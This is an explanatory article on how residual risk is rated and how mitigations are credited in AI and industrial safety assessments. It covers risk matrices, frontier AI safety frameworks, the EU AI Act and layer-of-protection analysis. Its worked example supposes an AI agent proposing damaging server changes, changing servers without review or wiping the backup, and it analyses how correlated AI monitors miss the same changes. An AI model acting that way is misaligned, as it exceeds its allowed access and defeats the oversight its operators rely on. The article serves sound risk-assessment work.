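# Residual risk ratings in AI safety assessments: how mitigations are credited and why dependence on human behaviour is hard to quantify

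## What residual risk means and where people enter it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have taken steps to reduce it. Engineers assess it for aircraft, chemical plants and consumer products, and companies and governments now assess it for artificial intelligence (AI). An assessor works out what harm an AI system could do, how likely and how serious that harm would be, which measures would prevent or limit it, and how much risk is left after taking those measures into account. The result, called the residual risk rating, is usually a short verdict such as low, medium or high.

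Many of the measures work only if people do their part. A filter that blocks dangerous requests gives no protection once an administrator switches it off, and a doctor who approves a model's advice without reading it won't catch its mistakes. A rating's human-factors dependence is how much it depends on what people do.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and many assessors call the probability "likelihood".

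In Guide 51, the likelihood of harm depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft medication instructions for patients going home. The hazard is that the model can write a wrong dose, and the severity of the harm ranges from a headache to death. Exposure depends on how many patients receive the drafts. The hazardous event is a wrong dose on a patient's sheet, but a pharmacist or the patient may notice it in time to prevent harm. Human behaviour is therefore part of the likelihood even before anyone adds a protective measure.

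A mitigation is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC's examples include safer design, protective devices, training and supervision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the word in the same sense for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems. It excludes steps such as transferring a risk to somebody else, so insurance is not a mitigation. A safeguard is a mitigation that acts while the system is in use, such as a filter or a human reviewer. A mitigation's credit is the reduction in risk that an assessor attributes to it.

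Residual risk is the risk that remains after assessors have credited every mitigation, and it is never zero. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000), a manual for American military engineers, treats residual risk as the sum of the risk that managers have knowingly accepted and the risk that nobody has identified. It says of the unidentified part, "It's real. It's important. But it's not measurable." Assessors therefore cannot rate that part, and a rating of "low" can describe only the hazards that somebody has identified.

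### Where the count starts

Inherent risk is the risk before crediting the mitigations being assessed. Assessors often assume that some protections are already in place. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), defines inherent risk as the level that exists before an agency applies new or additional controls, "assuming only existing baseline or standard controls are in place". Residual risk is the level after the agency applies the new controls.

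The choice of baseline can change a rating even when the system stays the same. For example, two agencies might buy the same chatbot, which comes with the supplier's filter against harmful answers. One agency treats the filter as part of the system and rates the inherent risk as medium. The other treats it as an added control, so it rates the inherent risk without the filter, as high. Both may then rate the residual risk as medium, in which case only the second agency appears to have reduced the risk.

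Counting a safeguard in the baseline can also leave it out of the tool's closing summary. Australian officials list in that summary the risks they rated medium or high at the inherent stage and the controls for each, as the Digital Transformation Agency explains in *Use case review and next steps*. If a baseline filter has already reduced a risk to low, that risk does not appear in the summary, and nobody has to explain there how well the filter works or who maintains it.

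### Where the practice came from

Early aircraft designers learned largely by trial and error. They flew an aircraft until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew again, an approach that became known as "fly-fix-fly". *The History of System Safety* explains that this was unacceptable for nuclear weapons and space travel, where the first accident could be too serious to accept as a way of learning. Engineers in those programmes had to look for hazards before the system ran. Their discipline, system safety, got an American military standard, MIL-STD-882, on 15 July 1969, according to the cover of its successor, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977).

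Nuclear engineers made the practice more numerical. By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault-tree analysis, a way to calculate the probability of complex chains of equipment failures. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the US Atomic Energy Commission directed a three-year, $3 million project that applied this method to reactor accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards their 1975 study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which examines both the probability of an accident and its consequences.

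The study nearly discredited the method, as NRC historian Thomas Wellock recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study*. The team had limited data, but its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid the uncertainty. An outside committee praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the commission disavowed the summary. Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had named small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. The team had correctly identified important sources of risk, including human error, but its final probabilities deserved much less confidence than it gave them.

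After fatal fires in 1965, 1966 and 1967, the British chemical company ICI appointed Trevor Kletz as its first technical safety adviser in 1968. According to C&I's *Safety first* (2016), a magazine history, ICI was the first chemical company to adopt numerical hazard analysis from nuclear work. Its engineers also developed the hazard and operability study, in which a team of specialists divides a design into small parts and asks how each could depart from its intended operation. According to AIChE's *Spotlight on Safety*, an explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974 and a toxic gas release at Bhopal in India in 1984 brought the subject to wide attention. *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* traces layer of protection analysis, a method for crediting separate safeguards against the same accident, to work inside individual firms. Several companies had published accounts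 of the method by 1997.

### What people decide with a rating

In the procedure that ISO/IEC recommend, assessors estimate the risk, compare it with the tolerable level, and reduce it further if it is too high. They repeat this until the remaining risk is tolerable. A rating therefore informs a choice between going ahead and doing more work first, and somebody has to make that choice. (How assessors combine likelihood and severity into a word such as "medium" is a separate matter, with its own difficulties.)

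For an Australian government agency, the inherent rating determines how much scrutiny a project receives. If every risk is low, the assessing officer may recommend that the agency accept the risks without a full assessment. If any risk is medium or higher, the officer must complete the full assessment, change the project until the risks are low, or decide against proceeding. When the inherent rating is high, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires an agency to report its reasons, its proposed mitigations and the residual risks to an accountable official, and to place the project under a designated board or a senior executive. Once the agency has decided to deploy the system, it must also review the project at least every 12 months. Because of the baseline problem, an agency that counts more controls as standard can end up with less oversight.

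American military practice puts more weight on who accepts the residual risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2000) required that residual mishap risk be reported to the appropriate authority and accepted by that authority. Under the policy then in force, as described in Gill's slides *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a programme manager could accept low and medium risks. Serious risks went to the programme executive officer, and high risks to the acquisition executive of the service or agency concerned. A representative of the people who would use the equipment also had to concur formally before a serious or high risk could be accepted.

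The 2012 edition of the standard dropped the term "residual risk". Gill links the change to the policy that officials must accept a risk before they expose anyone to it. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) instead distinguishes target risk, the level that a manager plans to reach through mitigation, from event risk, the level of the actual hardware and software during a particular test or deployment. AI assessments can blur the two. The Australian summary can include controls that an agency "will" apply as well as those it has applied, so a residual rating written during design is partly a forecast. Australian policy resolves this by requiring agencies to apply the agreed treatments before they deploy.

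Gill notes that an acceptance also holds only for a given configuration and operating conditions. A vendor may change an AI model without any action by the agency using it, so the Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to watch for changes made by vendors and to revisit the assessment after any material change in scope, usage or operation.

### Three ways people enter a rating

People configure and maintain technical safeguards. Suppose an engineer exempts one group of customers from a chatbot's filter in order to trace a fault, and forgets to restore it. The filter may have earned credit by doing very well in testing, but it no longer protects those customers. Process plants have the same problem. The National Academies report ample documentation that plants as built and maintained differ, sometimes substantially, from their original designs, and they cite Bhopal as evidence. According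 to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, the Bhopal plant had a scrubber and a flare, either of which should have dealt with the escaping vapour, but the scrubber was not operating and workers had removed the corroded pipe to the flare for replacement.

People also act as safeguards by reviewing what a system produces or by stopping it. For example, a caseworker might check a model's recommendation to end a benefit payment. Whether a wrong recommendation goes through depends on how much time the caseworker has, what information is on the screen and how easy it is to disagree. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies record who interprets an AI system's outputs, who monitors its performance and who can stop it in an emergency. This record is useful for establishing responsibility, but an assessor who wants to credit the caseworker's review needs to know how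 often the caseworker would catch an error.

In other cases the harm depends on the choices of people who neither work for the developer nor follow its procedures. A fraudster asks a model to write a message in a bank's name, and a pensioner who receives it decides whether to send money. Ordinary users can also make harmful choices, such as a patient who doubles a dose on a chatbot's advice. ISO/IEC ask designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. That works better for a careless user than for an attacker, such as the fraudster, who looks for whatever the designer failed to predict. Ziosi and colleagues judge that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature for frontier AI, because what such a system can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software around it.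 They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Assessing these roles requires different kinds of evidence. An inspector can check whether a filter is running, but a researcher has to plant errors to learn how well caseworkers catch them. There may be no realistic experiment for fraudsters, since the people of most interest will not volunteer. One person can also fill several roles, and a misunderstanding in one may carry over into another. For example, a doctor may choose the settings of a diagnostic tool and then review its output.

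ISO/IEC say designers should first make the product itself safer, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on information for users last. They rank mitigations this way because experience has shown that even well-designed guards can fail, that people bypass them, and that users might not follow instructions.

### Uncertain quantities and quantities that respond

Some of the numbers behind a rating are uncertain but can be estimated by testing. For example, if a filter and a collection of harmful requests both stay fixed, the share of requests that the filter misses has one true value, which an assessor can estimate by testing a random sample. Running four times as many tests roughly halves the margin of error. Engineers handle many equipment failures this way, and they have extended the approach to people with methods for estimating how often an operator errs at a defined task.

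Other numbers change because of the system or its safeguards. Once a filter is in public use, attackers can see which requests it blocks and reword them, so the share it misses may rise even if its code stays the same. A larger sample of last month's requests would give a more precise estimate of last month's miss rate, but the current rate may be higher.

Human review can shift in a similar way. Suppose a share *e* of a model's outputs contain a serious error, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of those errors. The share of outputs that carry a serious error past the reviewer is then *e* × *m*. If the developer halves *e* and the reviewer stays as alert as before, half as many errors get through. But a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake may start to skim. If *m* doubles as *e* halves, as many errors get through as before, and an assessor who still used the old value of *m* would wrongly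 report that the number had halved.

Changes in people's behaviour can also reduce risk. Users who have seen a chatbot invent a reference may check the next one, and some attackers will give up when a safeguard takes them too long to get past. An assessor who suspects such a change, whether helpful or harmful, needs measurements from actual use, repeated as conditions change, or at least an argument about the direction and size of the change. The rating itself can change behaviour, since managers who read "low" have less reason to pay for a second reviewer.

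## How a risk comes to be called low, medium or high

Assessors usually combine likelihood and severity using a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood down one side, bands of severity along the top and a rating in each cell. An assessor chooses a band for each and reads the rating where the two meet. The assessor then repeats this with the mitigations counted to get the residual rating. A mitigation can make a risk much smaller without changing its rating, because the risk may stay in the same cell or move to another cell with the same rating.

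### Reading a matrix

The matrix below comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, part of the pilot version of the Australian government's AI tool.

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
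| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Suppose an agency plans a chatbot that answers questions about student loans, and an officer worries that wrong answers will cost people money. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* defines moderate harm as "noticeable negative effects on the public" and major harm as "significant public harm causing distress and potentially lasting damage". If the officer rates the harm as major and its likelihood as "possible", the risk is high. Having staff check the answers might make the harm unlikely, which would lower the rating to medium. If a second check made the harm rare, the rating would still be medium.

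If the officer had rated the same harm moderate, the risk would have started at medium and the two checks together would have reduced it to low. The consequence bands contain no numbers, so the final rating depends on whether the officer judges the effects to be "noticeable" or "significant".

Officers rate eight kinds of risk in this way, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, the highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall inherent rating, and officers who are unsure or disagree must choose the higher rating. In the pilot, officers also counted planned mitigations at this first stage. They now explain at the residual stage how new controls influenced the rating, but the agency gives no rule for how far a particular control may lower it.

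The American military standard of 2012 uses more numbers to define its categories. The Department of Defense calls a mishap catastrophic if it could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million. A mishap is negligible if it causes no injury that leads to a lost working day and any financial loss is below $100,000. "Critical" and "marginal" lie between the two. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, and programmes must document any numerical definitions they use. The possible ratings are low, medium, serious and high.

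Large reductions in probability sometimes leave these ratings unchanged. A marginal hazard, such as one that could injure someone badly enough that they miss a day's work, is rated medium whether its probability is occasional, remote or improbable. A catastrophic hazard falls from high to serious and then to medium as it becomes less probable, but it never reaches low. Engineers can lower the rating further only by eliminating the hazard, and the department does not let them count a hazard as eliminated because of training, warnings or protective equipment.

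An assessor also has to decide whether the probability refers to a single item or a whole fleet. The department describes each level both ways. An "occasional" mishap is likely to happen at some point in the life of one item, and will happen several times across the fleet. The choice matters a great deal for AI systems with many users, because a rating of "improbable" that is fair for one conversation can be badly misleading for the whole service. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious harm in any one conversation, and it holds ten million conversations a day, it will cause about ten such harms a day.

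### Multiplying the band numbers

Many organisations number their likelihood and severity bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers to get a score. These scores can distort the risks, even though they look more precise than words. For example, each step on both scales might mean a factor of ten, with likelihood running from 0.001% a year in band 1 to 10% a year in band 5, and severity from a loss of $1,000 to a loss of $10 million. Multiplying the actual probability by the actual loss gives the expected loss, the average loss per year over a long period.

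| Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss per year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 1 ($1,000) | $100 | 5 |
| 3 (0.1%) | 3 ($100,000) | $100 | 9 |
| 1 (0.001%) | 5 ($10 million) | $100 | 5 |
| 2 (0.01%) | 3 ($100,000) | $10 | 6 |

The first three risks have the same expected loss, but one scores nearly twice as high as the others. The last risk has a tenth of the expected loss of a rare $10 million disaster but a higher score.

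The scores are also a poor measure of what a mitigation achieves. Cutting a risk's likelihood tenfold removes 90% of the expected loss, but the effect on the score depends on where the risk started. A cut that moves a risk from 5×5 to 4×5 lowers its score by a fifth, from 25 to 20, while one that moves a risk from 2×5 to 1×5 halves its score, from 10 to 5.

The error comes from multiplying band numbers, which work like exponents. When each step up is a factor of ten, multiplying the underlying quantities corresponds to adding their band numbers. With addition, the first three risks in the table all score 6 and the last scores 5, and every tenfold reduction lowers the score by one.

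Giving the bands numerical limits does not solve the problem of band edges. Suppose one likelihood band covers 1% to 10%. A filter that cuts the chance of harm from 9% to 1.2% removes most of the danger but leaves the risk in the same band. A much weaker filter that cuts the chance from 1.1% to 0.9% moves the risk down a band, so an assessor who reports only the bands would credit the weaker filter but not the stronger one.

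### Cox's critique

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices more generally and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes rate the smaller of two risks higher.

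Matrices do worst when the more probable harms tend to be milder, which is common in practice. Suppose a matrix measures probability and severity from zero to one and divides each into two bands at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above 0.5, medium if one is, and low if neither is. Suppose also that the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard on a list. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, and the size of the risk, which is the product of the two, is 0.14. A hazard with values of 0.6 and 0.15 is rated medium, but the product is only 0.09. Every medium risk on this list is smaller than every low one, so an official who dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

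Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blogger's account of the proof, explains why redrawing the boundaries cannot remove every error. Points with the same expected loss lie on a curve, but the cells of a matrix are rectangles, so some curves must pass through cells with different ratings. Cox therefore set three weaker requirements. Every risk rated high should be larger than every risk rated low. A small increase in likelihood and severity should not move a risk straight from low to high. Risks of equal size should get equal ratings, at least at the two extremes.

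Even these conditions leave designers little choice. Every cell in the lowest likelihood row and the lowest severity column must be rated low, because each includes risks close to zero. The only valid arrangement for a three-by-three matrix with three ratings has low along those two edges, high in the opposite corner and medium everywhere else.

Neither the Australian matrix nor the military one meets this standard, since both rate the worst harms as medium even at the lowest likelihood on their scales. This is a mistake if the rating is meant to measure expected loss. It makes more sense as a rule about which hazards to review, because an organisation may want somebody to examine every potentially fatal hazard, however rare. But "medium" then partly means "somebody should look at this", so it can't be read as an estimate of how much risk remains.

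Cox also found that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, because nobody can objectively assign an uncertain consequence to a severity band. For example, bad advice from a health chatbot might usually cause a day of discomfort and very occasionally a death. One assessor might rate the discomfort as minor and likely, while another might rate the death as severe and rare.

### The case for keeping matrices

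Defenders value matrices mainly as a way to sort risks quickly and get people talking about them. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, note that risk managers often use a matrix to prompt thinking about what could happen and how they might respond. They add that most of the theoretical criticism concerns matrices with numerical scales, and that few researchers have studied the merits of matrices without them. Some engineers avoid multiplying scores. Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, wrote in a comment on the blog Eight to Late that the programme defined all five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms for each class of risk.

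Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people understand risk matrices in two online experiments with 2,699 participants. In the first, they gave 1,426 members of the British public information about imaginary flood risks, using one of three matrix designs or a short paragraph of text. Participants answered questions such as which of two measures had reduced a risk more. Across both experiments, matrices were not always better than text. People did better when the labels on an uneven scale showed how fast it grew, for instance 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

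The participants were not professional assessors, but specialists have trouble with such scales too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic, with each equal step along an axis multiplying the value by the same amount.

These findings support using a matrix to decide which risks deserve a closer look, but they do not support treating a move from one cell to another as a measure of what a mitigation has achieved. Cox states that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively from the categories alone, and recommends that assessors explain the judgements behind each rating.

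### What "unlikely" means to different readers

Words for probability also cause disagreement. In describing mishaps across a fleet, the Department of Defense uses "unlikely" for both "remote" and "improbable" ones, although it expects remote mishaps to happen at some point and considers improbable ones only possible.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to prevent such confusion by giving its terms fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means a probability of at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that volunteers in 24 countries, reading sentences from the panel's reports, took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

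An assessor can follow the same practice by writing "unlikely (1% to 5% a year)", which makes the estimate clear, though not necessarily right. People filling in a matrix may also avoid its extreme bands, a habit called centering bias. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, lists it among the known flaws of matrices.

New South Wales has tried to reduce the role of individual judgement. According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the state replaced "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a process that automatically determines how much oversight a project needs. The same answers now always lead to the same level of oversight, but officials may still answer differently.

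### The scales that AI developers use

The companies that build frontier AI models use similar words, often for something other than residual risk. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, did rate residual risk. Staff scored each model before and after mitigations as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores after mitigation were medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were high or lower.

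OpenAI replaced this system in April 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the second version, which was current that December. This version has two thresholds, High and Critical, both defined by what a model can do. In biology, for instance, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

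The word "high" therefore changed its meaning. Under the 2023 rules, a high score after mitigation prevented release. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI can release a model with High capability once it judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI now decides only whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without a scale to show how close the decision was.

Microsoft also rates capability, using four levels from low to critical. In its framework, as METR quotes it, a model is a medium risk for weapons of mass destruction if it gives an existing expert some help in developing a known threat. The risk is critical if, among other things, the model makes it significantly easier for a person with little skill to develop and use such a weapon. Neither description includes how many people would try or how often a safeguard would stop them. Microsoft's "medium" is not comparable to an Australian agency's "medium".

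Other developers define their levels by what should happen next. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), green means routine deployment with monitoring, yellow means stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. The laboratory placed all the recent models it tested in the green and yellow zones. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out yellow for most of these models.

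Anthropic does give verdicts on the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. The summary table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has four:

| Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
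| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The table gives no probability or range for any of these phrases. A reader can see that Anthropic considers the last risk greater than the others, but not whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. Unlike a matrix, the fourth verdict states the size of the risk and the uncertainty about it separately. An Australian officer who was equally unsure would have to choose a higher rating, and a reader who saw only that rating could not tell whether the risk was large or poorly understood.

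For each risk, Anthropic also assesses both how much its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and how much risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can be small simply because competitors already offer something just as dangerous, so assessors need to specify which of the two a rating describes.

### How much the companies' frameworks commit them to

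*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each policy on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

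All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Many rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Unless a company specifies its limit, nobody outside it can check whether the residual risk is below that limit.

The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues, who all worked at the non-profit SaferAI, recorded whether a commitment was present and did not judge its quality. They took their criteria from an earlier framework that three of them helped write, and experts with a different view of good practice might have scored the companies differently. Anyone can check the policies for defined tolerances, so their absence is easier to verify than the exact percentages.

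*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a remedy proposed by a group of experts convened by the University of Oxford. Developers would define levels of risk in advance by the probability and severity of harm, and attach required mitigations to each level. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The group accepts that the margins of error would be too wide for this with some risks, such as loss of control over an AI system. For these risks, developers would describe a set of harmful scenarios and base the levels on how far each had come about. Where even that was impossible, they would fall back on measuring capabilities, as most already do.

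### What European rules require

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable. The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Providers must also consider how much knowledge and training they can expect users to have. When the Act passed in 2024, these requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so the date for a given product may have changed.

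Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk. Stelling and colleagues explain that these companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice.

According to the text METR reproduces, companies that sign the code must set measurable levels for each systemic risk they identify. They must define the levels by what a model can do, and may add other measures such as estimates of risk. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached. Companies must also explain how they use the levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case their assessment is wrong or a mitigation works less well than expected. They may go ahead with a model only if they find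 the risks acceptable. Each company proposes its own levels and margin, so two companies could follow the code and still accept different amounts of risk.

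## How a mitigation is turned into a reduction in risk

Australian officers use their own judgement to decide how far a new control lowers a rating. Process engineers have a more explicit method, layer of protection analysis. They first estimate how often an initiating event happens, meaning a fault or mistake that would cause an accident if nothing stopped it. They then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the safeguard fails when it has to act:

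residual frequency = frequency of the initiating event × probability that safeguard 1 fails × probability that safeguard 2 fails × …

### A worked example

Suppose a company lets an AI agent propose changes to its servers, and ten times a year the agent proposes one that would do serious damage. An engineer reviews every proposal and misses 1 damaging change in 10. A second engineer reviews whatever the first approves, and also misses 1 in 10. If a damaging change gets past both, the company restores the server from a backup, which fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of damaging events a year is

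10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one every thousand years on average. Suppose all these events are equally severe, so that the rating depends only on how often they happen. The company calls the risk low below 0.002 events a year, medium from 0.002 to 0.02, and high above that.

| Safeguards counted | Damaging events per year | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | High |
| First engineer | 1 | High |
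| Both engineers | 0.1 | High |
| Both engineers and the backup | 0.001 | Low |

The backup seems to account for all of the improvement in the table only because it comes last. Without the second engineer, the company would expect 0.01 events a year and the rating would be medium. Expressing each safeguard's credit as a factor is fairer. Each engineer cuts the frequency tenfold and the backup cuts it a hundredfold, in whatever order the assessor counts them.

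The low rating has little margin, since doubling any one of the four numbers would make it medium. The calculation also assumes that the second engineer is just as good at catching the changes that the first one missed as at catching any others, which is doubtful for two colleagues with similar training.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) defines credit for AI agents in a similar way. Credit is the probability of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. A control that has no effect on a particular route to catastrophe gets a factor of 1 for that route, however well it works on others. In the paper's simulation of a warehouse robot, the controls had a factor of about 1.5, which means they prevented about a third of the catastrophes. The simulation used assumed failure rates, so it illustrates the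 method but is not evidence about real robots.

### Adding up the routes to an accident

An accident usually has more than one possible cause, and an assessor who analyses only one will underestimate the risk. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) shows this with an accident at a fictitious fuel depot. The accident resembles the one at Buncefield in England in 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

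Workers at the depot fill a tank 50 times a year and connect the wrong tank 1 time in 200, or 0.25 times a year. An explosion also requires calm weather (a 3% chance), ignition (80%) and the failure of three safeguards (10% each). Multiplying these figures gives 6 explosions per million years. The target is 0.1 per million years, so the depot needs another safeguard that fails no more than about 1 time in 60.

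Chambers then adds four other causes, including a faulty level gauge and a ship that delivers too much fuel. The total rises to about 22 explosions per million years, so the extra safeguard must now fail no more than about 1 time in 220. An assessor who looked at each cause separately and designed for the worst one would have chosen a safeguard that fails nearly four times too often.

The server example has the same limitation. Its figure of 0.001 covers only damaging changes that the agent submits for review. If the agent could also change a server directly, the company would have to estimate how often it would make damaging changes that way and add that to the figure.

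### What a safeguard must do to earn credit

AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, requires a protection layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

A safeguard is effective if the whole chain of actions it relies on prevents the harm when it works as designed. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reviewed studies that fuel depots had submitted to the British regulator after Buncefield. Many claimed credit for an alarm but described only the sensor and the alarm itself, not who would respond or how they would stop the fuel. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI monitor. If a monitor misses 5% of damaging changes, and staff fail to stop 10% of those it flags, the safeguard fails 14.5% of the time.

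A safeguard is independent if it still works after the initiating event has happened and other safeguards have failed. At the fictitious depot, the high-level alarm takes its reading from the tank gauge, so Chambers gives it no credit when the gauge causes the overflow. Likewise, the 1-in-100 figure for the company's backup holds only if the agent cannot alter the backup. If one change wiped both the server and the backup, the chance of a failed restoration would be close to 100%.

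A safeguard is auditable if someone can check it periodically to confirm that it still works and still achieves the claimed probability of failure. The consultancy Primatech adds in *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* that a safeguard may qualify against one accident but not another. For instance, a backup can restore a deleted database, but it doesn't help after a faulty change has published customers' records.

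### The reliability bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safeguards into four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the bands for safeguards that act only on demand:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
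| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to safeguards that have to act no more than once a year, according to the industrial sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. For safeguards that have to act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. The company's backup would have to act about once in ten years, and its failure probability of 0.01 puts it at the boundary between levels 1 and 2. The first engineer faces ten damaging proposals a year, so the bands would not apply even if the standard covered human reviewers.

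A safeguard's calculated reliability depends heavily on assumptions about its upkeep. The 61508 Association calculates the risk reduction from a system of three pressure sensors, a controller and two shut-off valves, which workers test once a year. If the tests find every hidden fault, the system reduces risk by a factor of 777. A less favourable assumption about faults that the sensors share lowers this to 717. If the tests also find only 85% to 98% of hidden faults, depending on the part, the factor drops to 295. All three results fall within level 2, but the same equipment would fail more than twice as often under the last set of assumptions as under the first.

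Software fits this scheme less well. Hardware components often fail at random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from past records. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that software failures are systematic, meaning they come from faults in the design, so the same conditions can cause the same failure again. Developers of conventional safety software therefore earn higher levels by following more rigorous methods. Khlaaf argues that AI failures are too novel and unpredictable for the kind of figures engineers use for instruments. A company can still test how many damaging changes an AI monitor misses, but the result applies only to similar changes.

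### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the company installs two similar AI monitors, each of which misses 10% of damaging changes. If their failures were independent, both would miss 1% of damaging changes. But similar monitors probably share some weaknesses, so when one misses a change, the other is more likely to miss it too. When failures are linked in this way, multiplying their probabilities understates how often they happen together.

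Engineers often deal with this using the beta-factor model. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines the beta-factor as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with the others. If it is 0.2 for the two monitors, the calculation has two parts:

- Both monitors miss a change for a shared reason with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.
- Each monitor misses a change for its own reasons with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so both do so with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064.

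Together, the two monitors miss about 2.6% of damaging changes, over two and a half times the independent estimate. Adding a third monitor of the same kind would lower this only to about 2.05%. Adding more copies can't bring it below 2%, because the shared causes make them all miss the same changes.

When components are reliable, shared causes can account for most of the probability that they fail together, even if the beta-factor is small. In The 61508 Association's example, the beta-factor for the two valves is 10%, yet shared causes account for about nine-tenths of the probability that both fail.

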